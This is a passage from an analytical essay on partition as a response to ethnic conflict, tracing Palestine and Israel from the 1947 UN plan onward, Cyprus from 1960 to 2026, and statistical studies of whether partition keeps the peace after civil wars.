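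The historian Walid Khalidi defends this refusal in *The Hebrew Reconquista of Palestine* (2009). He writes that only one of the nine districts assigned to the Jewish state had a Jewish majority. He adds that Jews owned 1.7 million dunams in all of Palestine, while their state would cover 15 million (a dunam is a tenth of a hectare). The comparison exaggerates how much private Arab land was at stake, since the Jewish Virtual Library estimates that about 60% of the Jewish state was desert. Still, under the plan, Arabs were two-thirds of the population but would have received less than half of the country, and some 325,000 of them would have lived under a government they had not chosen.

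Khalidi also doubts that the Jewish acceptance was sincere. He argues that the Zionist leadership never intended to keep to the plan's borders, and notes that the second and third largest Jewish parties openly demanded the whole country. Because the Arab side rejected the plan, nobody found out whether Jewish leaders would have respected the borders in peacetime.

The General Assembly approved the plan on 29 November 1947 by 33 votes to 13, with ten abstentions. India and Pakistan, three months after their own partition, both voted against it. Nobody was ready to enforce the result. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on the Palestinian Question*, Britain had already told the UN that it would not impose a settlement by force unless both sides accepted it. The UN had no troops of its own.

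### From the vote to the armistice lines

Fighting began the next day. At first it was a civil war between Arab militias and the Haganah, the main Jewish armed force, while British troops prepared to leave. Arab fighters attacked Jewish traffic and nearly cut off Jewish Jerusalem. In April 1948 the Haganah went on the offensive and within weeks took Tiberias, Haifa and Safad. Also in April, two smaller Jewish groups, the Irgun and Lehi, killed at least 100 villagers at Deir Yassin. Days later Arab fighters killed 78 people in a medical convoy on its way to a Jewish hospital.

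Israel declared independence on 14 May 1948. Egypt, Transjordan, Syria, Iraq and Lebanon sent in armies the next day, turning a civil war into a war between states. This makes the case hard to classify in statistical comparisons. By 1949 about 6,000 Israelis had died, nearly 1% of the country's Jews. Estimates of Arab deaths are less certain but mostly exceed 10,000.

The 1949 armistice agreements left Israel with about 78% of Palestine, compared with about 20% in Peel's plan and 56% in the UN's. Transjordan held the West Bank, Egypt held Gaza, and Israel and Transjordan divided Jerusalem. No Arab state emerged in Palestine. Under the agreements, the armistice lines were military and did not settle anyone's territorial claims. Researchers have since used simulations to test possible borders for Jerusalem.

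Both sides of the partition debate can explain this war. Critics can say that the vote gave each side a reason to seize territory before the British left. Partitionists can answer that Britain had announced its withdrawal two months before the vote, and that there had been serious violence since 1920. The Israeli historian Benny Morris, quoted in a review by Mohammed Amin, calls the war the "almost inevitable result" of more than half a century of friction. A British departure without a plan would probably not have been peaceful either. But the UN chose the most dangerous way to partition the country, announcing borders that one side had sworn to resist and then leaving the armies to decide them.

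### Why the Palestinians left

About 700,000 to 750,000 Palestinian Arabs, more than half of the Arab population, became refugees. In *The Birth of the Palestinian Refugee Problem Revisited*, Morris describes four waves. The first, before April 1948, included many middle-class families from the towns. The second and largest came with the Haganah's offensive from April to June. The third and fourth followed Israeli advances in July and in October and November. The army cleared more villages along the new borders until 1950.

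Israeli officials long said that Arab leaders had told people to leave. After the state opened some of its archives in the 1980s, Morris found such orders in a few places but no general one. He also published an Israeli intelligence report from June 1948 that attributed about 70% of the departures up to then to attacks by Jewish forces and about 5% to Arab orders. In July, Israeli troops expelled at least 50,000 people from the towns of Lydda and Ramle.

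The remaining dispute is mostly about intention. Morris concluded in the 1980s that the refugee problem came from the war and not from a plan, although he later gave more weight to earlier Zionist discussions of transfer. Khalidi treats Plan Dalet, the Haganah's plan for the spring of 1948, as a master plan for conquest, and the historian Nur Masalha sees transfer as a central Zionist aim. Plan Dalet let commanders destroy hostile villages and expel people who resisted, but historians have found no document ordering a general expulsion of the Arabs. Other historians, such as Efraim Karsh, put most of the blame on Arab leaders, who they say started the war and abandoned their own people.

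In June 1948 the Israeli cabinet decided not to let the refugees return during the war, and the army destroyed many villages or gave their land to Jewish settlers. That December the General Assembly resolved that refugees who wished to live in peace with their neighbours should be able to return. Israel regarded them as a hostile population and offered in 1949 to take back 100,000, but only as part of a peace settlement. Under Ther's definition, flight becomes ethnic cleansing when a state stops refugees from returning because of their ethnicity. By that definition, Israel's decision to keep the refugees out matters more than why they left, which is more disputed.

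Both Arabs and Jews were displaced, though far more Arabs than Jews. Transjordan's forces expelled the Jews of Jerusalem's Old City, and no Jewish community remained in the West Bank or Gaza.

The Peel Commission had thought that 225,000 Arabs might have to be moved, with treaties, compensation and new land. The war displaced about three times as many with none of these. It also gave Israel a secure Jewish majority, which neither plan's proposed borders would have done.

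### The Jews of the Arab countries

More than 800,000 Jews left Arab countries between 1948 and the early 1970s, and about 600,000 of them settled in Israel. In 1950 Iraq let its Jews emigrate if they gave up their citizenship, and a year later it froze the property of those who had registered to leave. More than 120,000 left, mostly by air. Almost 50,000 Jews flew from Yemen to Israel in 1949 and 1950. Egypt expelled thousands after the Suez war of 1956. Most of Morocco's much larger community left gradually.

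Some Israelis describe the Jewish migration from Arab countries and the Palestinian exodus as an exchange of populations. The numbers are similar, but no treaty linked the two, and the Palestinians had not expelled Jews from those countries. Some Jews fled riots, arrests and confiscation, while others wanted to live in a Jewish state, whose agents encouraged them to come.

These migrations show that partition can endanger minorities far from the new border. Iraqi Jews lived hundreds of miles from Palestine and had no part in its division, but after 1948 their government treated them as possible agents of Israel.

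Israel gave the newcomers citizenship, although many spent years in transit camps. Jordan, formerly Transjordan, also gave citizenship to most of its Palestinian refugees, but Lebanon, Syria and Egypt did not. The UN agency for Palestinian refugees now has about 5.9 million people registered, most of them descendants of those who fled in 1948.

### The Palestinians who stayed

About 150,000 Palestinians remained in Israel. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) puts them at 13% of the population in 1949 and 20% by 2019. They became citizens and could vote, but most lived under military government until 1966 and needed permits to leave their districts. The state took much of their land. In October 1956 border police in the village of Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly fifty people who were coming home from work and did not know a curfew had begun.

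Palestinian citizens of Israel have not rebelled as some of Northern Ireland's Catholics did, even though they faced harsher restrictions in the early years. Deadly clashes have occurred, notably in 2000 and 2021. Partition theorists would favour the explanation that in 1949 they were too few and too closely watched to resist. Another explanation is that they had votes, and later more freedom and better living standards, which made politics more attractive than war. Their share of the population has grown since 1949 without an insurgency, which fits the second explanation better.

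### The occupation since 1967

In June 1967 Israel captured the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza, along with Egyptian and Syrian territory. At least 200,000 Palestinians fled or left, but about a million came under Israeli military rule without becoming citizens. Israel then built settlements among them. By 2025 about half a million settlers lived in the West Bank and more than 200,000 in East Jerusalem. The two peoples whom the 1948 war had separated were again living in the same territory, which the Israeli army controlled, but they were subject to different legal systems.

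A Palestinian uprising began in 1987. The Oslo accords of 1993 created a Palestinian Authority with limited powers in parts of the West Bank and Gaza, but left borders, refugees, settlements and Jerusalem for later talks, which failed. A second uprising from 2000 to 2005 killed about 3,000 Palestinians and 1,000 Israelis. *Putting away the partitionist's knife* (2011), an essay on the pro-Palestinian site The Electronic Intifada, noted that diplomats were insisting more fervently on two states just as the settlements were making them less feasible.

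Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005, and the Islamist movement Hamas took control there in 2007. On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. By the end of 2025 Israel's military response had killed more than 70,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel denies.

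That same month Britain, France, Canada and Australia recognised a Palestinian state, bringing the total to more than 150. A ceasefire in October 2025 left Israeli troops in just over half of Gaza, behind a new dividing line. In November the UN Security Council authorised an international force for the territory and referred to a possible path to Palestinian statehood. Almost eighty years after the UN first voted for two states, the Palestinian state still had no agreed borders and did not control its territory.

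### Was the separation incomplete?

In *The Holy Land Divided* (2001), Alexander Downes used this case to defend partition. He blamed the continuing trouble on incomplete separation and recommended organised population transfers, which he thought would give armed groups less reason to expel people themselves.

Some of the history supports him. The two peoples were most separated between 1949 and 1967, and they killed far fewer of each other in those years than in 1948 or during the second uprising. The worst violence since then has mostly involved territories that Israel occupied without either annexing them or leaving them entirely. Egypt and Jordan, which are sovereign states with recognised borders, made peace with Israel in 1979 and 1994.

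The reply is that the separation itself caused the lasting grievance. Refugees began crossing the armistice lines almost at once, at first mostly to recover belongings, harvest crops or see relatives, though some came to attack Israelis. Israeli soldiers shot many of those who crossed, and Israel raided villages and army posts across the lines. Palestinians founded the Fatah movement in the late 1950s and the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1964, before the occupation began, and both wanted to recover the land lost in 1948.

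In *When Will We Part with Partition Theory*, the political scientist Erin Jenne criticises partition theory for relying on the security dilemma. Palestinian refugees had reasons to fear Israel, but many also wanted their homes back, and moving them further from Israelis could not satisfy that wish. Dubnov and Robson think partition turned a local and regional conflict into an international one that looks insoluble.

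Gaza is the hardest case for Downes. After 2005 no Israelis lived there, a fortified fence surrounded it, and about 70% of its people were refugees from 1948 or their descendants. It was the most thoroughly separated part of the country, and the deadliest war of the conflict began there. A partitionist could answer that Gaza was never sovereign, since Israel controlled its airspace, its coast and most of its crossings. That is fair, but a sovereign Gaza would have been free to import weapons, and few Israeli governments would have accepted that from neighbours who still claimed the land across the fence.

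## Cyprus, 1963–1974 and after

Advocates of partition can cite Cyprus more confidently than any other case. *Historical, Tactical, and Strategic Lessons from the Partition of Cyprus*, by the political scientist Dan Lindley (2007), reports that fewer than 20 people died in and along the dividing line in the three decades after the Turkish invasion of 1974. War has not returned since, but no one has negotiated a settlement.

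### The constitution of 1960

At independence about 80% of the island's people were Greek Cypriots and 18% Turkish Cypriots. Many Greek Cypriots wanted *enosis*, or union with Greece, and in 1955 an armed group called EOKA began fighting the British to get it. Many Turkish Cypriots came to want *taksim*, or partition, and formed an armed group of their own. Britain recruited Turkish Cypriots as auxiliary police against EOKA, which worsened relations between the two communities. About 600 people died before the fighting stopped in 1959.

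Britain, Greece and Turkey then agreed on a constitution that shared power between the communities. The president had to be a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on foreign policy, defence and security. Turkish Cypriots received three of the ten ministries, 30% of the seats in parliament and 40% of the places in the army. Tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members, so eight of the fifteen Turkish Cypriots in the fifty-seat parliament could block a tax.

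Under a Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey promised to protect this arrangement and to prevent both *enosis* and partition. If they could not agree on what to do, each could act alone to restore the constitution. Another treaty let Greece station 950 soldiers on the island and Turkey 650. Lindley thinks these treaties made it almost certain that any conflict in Cyprus would involve both countries.

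The new government soon stopped working. The president, Archbishop Makarios, refused to set up the separate Turkish municipalities that the constitution required. Turkish Cypriot members of parliament responded by blocking taxes, and the vice-president vetoed a plan for a mixed army. On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments that would have reduced or removed the quotas and vetoes. Turkey rejected them on 16 December. Five days later a police check in Nicosia, the capital, ended in a shooting that killed two Turkish Cypriots, and fighting spread quickly. Both communities had been stockpiling weapons since independence.

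Critics of partition often recommend power-sharing, which lasted three years in Cyprus. But Cyprus was a poor test of it, because outsiders had written the constitution and many leaders on both sides still hoped for the outcomes it prohibited.

### The Green Line and the enclaves

On 30 December 1963 a British general, Peter Young, drew a ceasefire line across a map of Nicosia with a green pencil. The city has had a "Green Line" ever since. United Nations peacekeepers arrived in March 1964 and soon numbered almost 6,400.

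By August 1964 the fighting had killed more than 500 people, about two-thirds of them Turkish Cypriots. Around 25,000 Turkish Cypriots, roughly a quarter of the community, had left their homes. Most moved to enclaves that Turkish Cypriot fighters guarded, and the government restricted supplies to the enclaves until 1968.

The geographer Richard Patrick investigated, village by village, how Turkish Cypriots came to move into the enclaves. He found that the great majority of refugees left only after Greek Cypriots had killed, abducted or harassed people in or near their village. Most expected to be home within months and left their furniture behind. Turkish Cypriot leaders recommended leaving before any such incident in only a few cases, although they later discouraged people from going back. Some Greek Cypriot writers say these leaders created the enclaves to prepare for partition, which Lindley,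 relying on Patrick, thinks is largely wrong.

Lindley calls Cyprus close to a textbook case of the security dilemma. His figures on mixed villages support this only in part.

| Year | Villages | Mixed villages | Mixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1891 | 802 | 346 | 43% |
| 1931 | 694 | 252 | 36% |
| 1960 | 623 | 114 | 18% |
| 1970 | 503 | 48 | 10% |

The number of mixed villages fell fastest in the 1960s, as the theory predicts. But almost a hundred villages had stopped being mixed by 1931, long before the communities were at war. Separate schools and churches, and marriage within each community, were probably already dividing them.

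In November 1967 Greek Cypriot forces attacked two Turkish Cypriot villages. Turkey threatened to invade, and Greece withdrew thousands of soldiers it had secretly sent to the island. Killings between the communities then became rare, and their representatives began talks in 1968.

### The coup and the invasion

The next crisis began with a quarrel among Greek Cypriots. Makarios had given up on *enosis* as a practical aim, and Greece's military junta wanted him removed. On 15 July 1974 officers loyal to the junta overthrew him and made Nikos Sampson, a former EOKA gunman, president. Turkey invaded on 20 July, citing the Treaty of Guarantee. Within days the junta collapsed and Sampson resigned.

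Turkey held only a small area around the northern port of Kyrenia at that point. Peace talks opened in Geneva, but the Turkish army attacked again on 14 August and controlled about 37% of the island two days later. Lindley considers the first landing legal under the treaty but thinks the occupation became illegal once it was clear that Turkey would not restore the 1960 constitution.

Between 160,000 and 200,000 Greek Cypriots, about a third of the community, fled south. The European Commission of Human Rights later found that Turkish soldiers had killed and raped civilians. Greek Cypriot gunmen massacred Turkish Cypriot villagers, including 126 people from three villages near Famagusta.

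Tens of thousands of Turkish Cypriots were still in the south. On 2 August 1975, at talks in Vienna, the two sides agreed that these people could move north with the UN's help. Greek Cypriots in the north could leave or stay, with schools, priests and medical care if they stayed. Unlike the Greek–Turkish exchange of 1923, the agreement did not require anyone to move. The UN took about 8,000 Turkish Cypriots north within weeks, bringing the total who had moved to around 50,000.

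The promise to those who stayed was kept much less well. About 20,000 Greek Cypriots were still in the north when the fighting ended, but harassment and restrictions drove most of them out. The UN force still delivers basic supplies to the remaining minority, including 283 Greek Cypriots and 45 Maronites, members of a small Christian community (United Nations, 2026).

### How a frozen conflict lasts

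In a frozen conflict, large-scale fighting has stopped but the parties have not reached a settlement. In Cyprus, several arrangements keep the fighting from restarting, and some of them also make a settlement less likely.

A buffer zone about 180 kilometres long keeps the two armies apart. It is only a few metres wide in parts of old Nicosia and more than seven kilometres wide elsewhere. Lindley found that incidents are far more common where it is narrow, because soldiers there can easily insult each other or shine searchlights into the opposing posts. UN patrols try to settle these disputes before anyone shoots. In June 2026 the UN force had 759 soldiers and 62 police officers, and its annual budget was about $57 million, a third of which Cyprus paid. Outsiders can afford to keep the force there almost indefinitely.

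Turkish Cypriot leaders declared the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, north of the zone, in 1983. Only Turkey recognises it, and the UN Security Council called the declaration legally invalid. The north uses the Turkish lira, receives Turkish subsidies and has no direct flights to most of the world. Greek Cypriots worry that ordinary cooperation could gradually turn into recognition. In a letter in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on his Mission of Good Offices in Cyprus* (2026), the Turkish Cypriot leader complained that the Greek Cypriot side had refused even friendly matches between under-14 teams. The Greek Cypriot side had replied that sports federations might fine its clubs. This isolation is meant to discourage secession, but it also makes the north more dependent on Turkey.

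Turkey is the north's guarantor in practice and keeps tens of thousands of soldiers there. In 2007 Lindley thought they could conquer the rest of the island in perhaps three days. Greek Cypriots therefore have little hope of retaking the north by force, and Turkish Cypriots can feel safe without a compromise. But no Turkish Cypriot leader can realistically agree to a settlement that Turkey opposes. (A border between humans and digital minds might have no outside power strong enough to guarantee it.)

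Settlers from Turkey make it harder to reverse the division. The Cyprus government's *The Cyprus Question* accuses Turkey of moving in more than 160,000 people to change the island's population. As a party to the dispute, the government has reason to prefer a high figure. *Population and Politics in north Cyprus* (Hatay, 2017) examines the north's 2011 census, but estimates still vary widely, depending partly on whether researchers count students, temporary workers and the Cyprus-born children of settlers. Many settlers now have homes, jobs and votes in the north, and negotiators have to decide whether they can stay under a settlement.

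Leaders on both sides may reasonably prefer the present division to a risky compromise. In an invented example, a leader values a reunification that works at 100, one that collapses at −100 and the present division at 40. If the chance of success is *p*, reunification is worth trying only when 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) is greater than 40, so *p* must be above 0.7. If the leader valued the division at 0, *p* would only have to be above 0.5. A settlement therefore needs a better chance of success to be worth trying when the division is peaceful and fairly comfortable.

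### Open crossings and the Annan Plan

For almost thirty years most Cypriots could not cross the line. On 23 April 2003 the Turkish Cypriot authorities unexpectedly opened it, and hundreds of thousands of people crossed within weeks. Many went to see the houses they had lost, and some current occupants invited them in for coffee. Lindley, who is sceptical of reunification, acknowledges that there were remarkably few incidents.

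A year later both communities voted on a plan named after Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general. It would have created a federation of two states, one mainly Greek Cypriot and the other mainly Turkish Cypriot. The Turkish Cypriot state would have had about 29% of the island, so more than half of the Greek Cypriot refugees could have gone home under Greek Cypriot administration. Others would have received compensation or part of their property. Turkey would have withdrawn most of its troops over several years, but the Treaty of Guarantee would have remained in force and tens of thousands of settlers could have stayed.

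On 24 April 2004, 65% of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted the plan and 76% of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it. It needed both majorities, so it failed.

Greek Cypriots objected to the troops, the guarantee and the limits on refugees' return. They also had little to lose by voting no, because the European Union had already agreed to admit the Republic of Cyprus a week after the vote, with or without a settlement. Lindley points out that requiring a settlement first would have let Turkey block Cyprus's membership, but dropping the requirement removed the EU's main means of influencing Greek Cypriots. Turkish Cypriots voted for reunification but remained isolated.

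Lindley also argues that the plan repeated the mistakes of 1960 by including quotas and leaving scope for deadlock. Its supporters could answer that it dealt with deadlock better. No single politician would have had a veto, although federal government decisions would have needed some support from each community, and foreign judges on the supreme court could have broken ties. Success would still have depended on how willing the two communities were to make the plan work, and the result of the vote was not encouraging.

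The crossings may have made a settlement both easier and harder to reach. They gave people evidence that they could meet safely, which raises *p* in the example. They also made the division easier to live with, which raises the value of leaving things as they are.

### Property and missing people

Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, owned land in Kyrenia that she could not reach after 1974. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that she still legally owned it. The authorities in the north claimed to have taken over such land under their own constitution, but the court gave this no legal effect because the north was not a recognised state. The court held Turkey responsible because its army effectively controlled the area. Turkey refused to pay her compensation until 2003, when it paid more than a million euros.

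More than a thousand other owners brought similar cases. Under pressure from the court, the Turkish Cypriot authorities created a commission in 2005 that could return property, exchange it for property in the south or pay compensation. In *Demopoulos v. Turkey* (2010), the court decided that Greek Cypriots had to apply to this commission before bringing a case to Strasbourg. It said that accepting the commission did not make the occupation legal, but it would not require Turkey to evict everyone living in the owners' houses, because some 35 years had passed and other families had lived in many of them for decades.

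Under *Loizidou*, an owner kept her title however long the occupation lasted. *Demopoulos* left the title intact but made an owner more likely to receive money instead of the house. Paying money protects people who had no part in the original expulsion, but it also lets an occupying state improve its position by waiting. By the end of 2022, the commission had received about 7,000 claims and had settled or decided only about 1,400. Turkish Cypriots also have claims to the property they left in the south, which the Republic manages and where many Greek Cypriot refugees live.

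The two leaders still quarrel over property. The Republic has prosecuted foreigners for dealing in Greek Cypriot land in the north, and in June 2026 a court sentenced one of them to two and a half years in prison. The Turkish Cypriot leader calls such prosecutions politically motivated, while the Greek Cypriot leader calls the use of the land illegal.

The search for the dead has gone better. A committee with members from both communities lists 2,002 people who disappeared in the violence of 1963–64 and 1974. Its mixed teams of scientists had identified 1,076 of them by June 2026. The families of the other 926 are still waiting, and many potential witnesses are old or dead.

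### The talks up to late 2026

Another round of negotiations, held at Crans-Montana, Switzerland, in 2017, came close to an agreement but failed amid disagreements over Turkish troops and the guarantor powers. Ersin Tatar, who became Turkish Cypriot leader in 2020, demanded recognition of two separate states, which Greek Cypriots refused to discuss.

On 19 October 2025 Tufan Erhürman, who favours a federation, defeated Tatar by about 63% to 36%. By May 2026 he had met the Greek Cypriot leader, Nikos Christodoulides, six times. Christodoulides wants to resume negotiations from the point they reached in 2017. Erhürman first wants agreement on how to negotiate, including a deadline, a presidency that alternates between the communities and an assurance that Turkish Cypriots will not return to isolation if Greek Cypriots walk away. The last demand is an attempt to ensure that Greek Cypriots would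 lose more from failure than they did in 2004.

Progress has been slow. The leaders agreed on 9 November to open two new crossings, after an earlier plan for four failed. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief to host Cypriot leaders in New York*, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, will meet both leaders on 10 December. He hopes to restart full negotiations before his term ends on 31 December (Cyprus Mail's *Guterres aims for resumption of Cyprus negotiations ‘before end of term’* (2026)).

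Meanwhile, both armies have been fortifying their lines. The Greek Cypriot National Guard has 340 prefabricated concrete firing positions, 13 of them inside the buffer zone, and the Turkish army is digging long trenches. The UN recorded 118 military violations in October 2023 and 20 in May 2026. The lowest monthly count was ten, in January 2025, when Tatar was still in office, so the new talks cannot explain all of the decline.

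The buffer zone can still cause a crisis. The authorities in the north claim part of a plateau near the village of Pyla, and in early 2026 their police began restricting access to it. On 15 April Turkish forces assembled 15 armoured vehicles on the ceasefire line nearby. Nobody died, but in June the Turkish Cypriot police briefly detained a Greek Cypriot firefighter whom UN peacekeepers were escorting.

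### Did separation keep the peace?

According to Kaufmann's theory, the killing stopped because few people remained within reach of the other side. *What's in a Line?*, a statistical critique by Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl, attributes the peace partly to Turkey's military superiority and to the attention of NATO, to which both Greece and Turkey belong.

Several episodes fit the explanation based on Turkish power. In 1996 Greek Cypriot motorcyclists broke into the buffer zone during a protest. A crowd in the north beat one demonstrator to death, and after his funeral Turkish forces shot another. The next year Cyprus ordered Russian anti-aircraft missiles, Turkey threatened to attack them, and Cyprus never deployed them. Lindley thinks the Republic learned from these failures that provocation would not work, which separation alone would not have taught it.

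But Turkey was also much stronger than Cyprus before 1974, and its coast is only about 70 kilometres away. This did not prevent the killings of 1963–64, the attack of 1967 or the coup. Turkey's strength seems to have deterred people more reliably once its army was on the island, behind a clear line. Lindley therefore treats the two explanations as connected, because partition made clear to everyone where the Turkish army was and what would happen if they attacked it.

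The calm after 1967 is harder to interpret. Turkish Cypriots were only partly separated from Greek Cypriots and Turkey had few troops on the island, yet the two communities rarely killed each other. The enclaves, the UN force and Turkey's threat to invade could all have contributed.

Since 2003, millions of crossings have led to very little violence, which is some evidence against the idea that contact itself is dangerous. Kaufmann could reply that visitors go home, and that nobody has tested what would happen if the communities lived together again without the Turkish army. Cyprus fits his original theory better than the later version, which required sovereignty, because the north has stayed at peace for decades without recognition.

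Pyla, a village inside the buffer zone, is a small test of whether the two communities can live together, since both Greek and Turkish Cypriots have continued to live there since 1974. The village has illegal casinos and a good deal of crime, and UN police patrol it on foot. In April 2026, while soldiers and police were confronting each other on the plateau, women from both communities were meeting in the village every week to sew.

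## Statistical comparisons across civil wars

The histories of Ireland, India, Palestine and Cyprus cannot show what would have happened without a new border. Statistical studies try to address this by comparing many wars that ended in partition with many that did not. Researchers also disagree about these comparisons, largely over what counts as a partition or a failed peace.

### The first large comparison

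Sambanis published the first large test in 2000. He listed 125 civil wars since 1944 and counted 21 partitions among them. He defined partition as any outcome that changed both the borders and where people lived, even if other states did not recognise it, so Northern Cyprus counted as well as Bangladesh.

The raw figures show how often war returned. The totals shrink over time because some of the wars had ended too recently.

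| Years after the war | War returned after partition | War returned without partition |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 5 of 21 (24%) | 27 of 104 (26%) |
| Five | 5 of 19 (26%) | 24 of 95 (25%) |
| Ten | 5 of 11 (45%) | 24 of 70 (34%) |

The 27 failures without partition include eight wars that had never stopped. Leaving them out gives 19 failures in 96 wars, or 20%, which makes partition look slightly worse than the alternatives. Violence short of war continued after about half of the wars in each group.

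Sambanis then adjusted for other differences between the wars, such as how many people they harmed and how they ended. He estimated that partition after an ethnic war lowered the chance of two years of peace by about 3 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from a 37-point reduction to a 30-point increase. The study therefore doesn't support partition, but it can't rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

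An earlier version of the study, *Ethnic partition as a solution to ethnic war* (Sambanis, 1999), suggested that combining ethnic groups might work better than separating them. Sambanis thought credible and fair government mattered most.

### Does recognition matter?

Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, objected that Sambanis had grouped very different arrangements under one label. They expected a recognised state to keep the peace better than an autonomous region or an unrecognised state. Two sovereign governments have fewer decisions to make together, and they lose easy ways to pressure each other, such as blocking a shared parliament or withholding taxes.

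One study divided 72 ethnic civil wars between 1945 and 2002 into four groups by how they were settled. It counted the peace as failed if the former enemies returned to violence within two years, even at a level well below civil war.

| Settlement | Renewed violence within two years |
|---|---|
| Partition into recognised states | 14% |
| De facto separation | 50% |
| One state without autonomy | 63% |
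| Autonomy within one state | 67% |

The advantage of partition remained statistically significant after adjusting for the length and deadliness of the war, the size of the army, income and peacekeeping. But the 14% failure rate is based on only seven partitions, which created Pakistan, Israel, Bangladesh, Namibia, Eritrea, Bosnia and Croatia. Only Israel's counted as a failure.

Chapman and Roeder also found that all seven partitioned countries became more democratic. All had been very undemocratic before the war, so they had more room to improve, but they improved more than their starting point would predict. Sambanis had found a similar pattern in his own data but distrusted it because nobody had measured democracy in unrecognised territories such as Abkhazia. Chapman and Roeder filled some of those gaps with estimates.

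### How complete was the separation?

Kaufmann's theory predicts that a partition will work if it leaves few people on the wrong side of the new border, so a study that treats all partitions alike is a poor test of it. In *Partitioning to Peace*, Johnson (2008) built an index of how completely each partition separated the warring groups and applied it to the civil wars that ended in partition between 1945 and 2004.

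A simplified measure, invented for illustration, shows how such an index can work:

score = 1 − (minority's share after partition ÷ minority's share before)

A score of 1 means the minority has gone, and 0 means its share has not changed. In Indian Punjab, the Muslim share fell from 30% to less than 2%, for a score above 0.93. In West Bengal, it fell from about 30% to 19%, for a score of 0.37. The score depends heavily on the territory chosen. Muslims made up about a quarter of undivided India and a tenth of India in 1951, so the score for the whole country is only about 0.6.

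Johnson found that where partition had separated the groups completely, neither war nor lower-level violence returned for at least five years. These partitions did better than both incomplete partitions and other ways of ending ethnic wars. By comparison, in his later dissertation he put the rate of renewed conflict after ethnic civil wars at 60%, counting any year with more than 25 deaths as renewed conflict.

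This is the best statistical evidence for Kaufmann's view, but it comes from few cases. Complete separation also tends to follow a crushing victory, since armies rarely expel a whole population without winning first. The victory itself might keep the peace, as Turkey's military strength may have done in Cyprus.

In the dissertation, Johnson also rejects part of Kaufmann's theory. He traced migration and violence through the war between Georgia and Abkhazia in 1992 and 1993, and concluded that separating ethnic groups does not end a war already under way. He thinks separation can help after the war, because a weak new state, a minority inside it and that minority's kin state next door are a dangerous combination. If that is right, a stronger state might also keep the peace without removing anyone.

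### Replicating Chapman and Roeder

In 2009, Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reran Chapman and Roeder's main analysis and got exactly the same results. They then made three changes, one at a time. A positive number in the table below means that peace was more likely after partition than in a single state without autonomy. The numbers are not percentages.

| Change to the analysis | Estimated effect of partition | Significant at the 5% level? |
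|---|---|---|
| None | 2.43 | Yes |
| Count only a return to civil war as failure | 1.35 | No |
| Keep only the 39 nationalist wars | 1.65 | No (p = 0.12) |
| Recode Croatia | 1.37 | Barely |

Chapman and Roeder's theory is about what stops a conflict from escalating, so the critics argued that partition should prevent new civil wars as well as smaller clashes. When they tested this, the estimate fell by almost half. But only 16 of the 72 conflicts had returned to full civil war, which makes any effect harder to detect.

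Chapman and Roeder wanted to explain wars in which a group claims a state of its own, but their 72 cases included a communist rebellion in Burma and the Algerian civil war of the 1990s. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl next restricted the analysis to the 39 cases they judged to be about self-determination. The p-value rose to 0.12, meaning that if partition made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 12% of the time.

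Thirty-nine wars are too few to settle whether partition affects nationalist wars. The estimate fell by about a third but stayed positive, and almost any result becomes less certain when researchers discard nearly half of their cases. Chapman and Roeder had also made the opposite change, adding all the non-ethnic wars and using Sambanis's original definitions, and the effect of partition had remained significant.

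The replication also casts doubt on their claim about sovereignty. Recognised partitions did better than de facto separations, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

### One case among seven

The dispute over Croatia shows how much can depend on a single coding decision. Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991 and fought the Yugoslav army until a ceasefire in January 1992. Serbs in the Krajina region then tried to break away from Croatia, and the Croatian army defeated them in 1995.

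Chapman and Roeder recorded a failed de facto separation in Croatia in 1992 and a successful partition in 1995. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl pointed out that Croatia was not partitioned in 1995, because the Krajina Serbs lost. In their view, the partition was Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia in 1991, and another war followed almost at once. Their account is more convincing, although one could treat 1991 to 1995 as a single war.

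Under the original coding, one of seven partitions failed (14%). The correction removes a success and adds a failure, so two of seven failed (29%). Changing one case among the 65 wars without a recognised partition would have moved their failure rate by less than two percentage points.

The change also affects whether the result is statistically significant. Suppose that partition has no effect and that each of the seven peace settlements has a 60% chance of failing, about the average for the others. The chance of at most one failure is then 0.4⁷ + 7 × 0.6 × 0.4⁶, or about 2%, and the chance of at most two is about 10%. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so in this simple calculation the result is significant only if the war in Croatia is not counted as a failure.

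### A larger dataset

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl then compiled their own list of 145 civil wars from 1945 to 1999. They made a strict list of 12 partitions and a lenient one that added as many as ten doubtful cases. With either list, they found that partition had no significant effect on whether war returned, both across all wars and among ethnic wars alone. Peace was more likely to last in richer countries with growing economies, and less likely to last in countries that depended on exporting raw materials.

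These estimates are also very imprecise. For the strict list and all civil wars, the data are consistent with partition cutting the odds of peace to about a twentieth, multiplying them by four, or anything in between. In one version of the analysis, partition after ethnic wars seemed to reduce violence short of war, but the result was unstable.

They also tried matching, which compares each partitioned country with an undivided one that was similar in other measured respects. With their strict list, peace was 33 percentage points less common after partition (p = 0.07). When they applied the same method to Chapman and Roeder's data, peace was 29 points more common after partition, but neither result was statistically significant. Few undivided countries closely resembled the partitioned ones, so neither figure deserves much weight. The authors called their evidence suggestive and said no study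 had identified the precise effect of partition.

### Secessions counted as partitions

O'Leary complains that these studies count secessions as partitions. Most of Chapman and Roeder's cases do not meet his definition of partition, which requires a new border. Eritrea, Namibia, Bangladesh, Bosnia and Croatia all became independent within existing borders, and only India and Palestine were divided along new ones.

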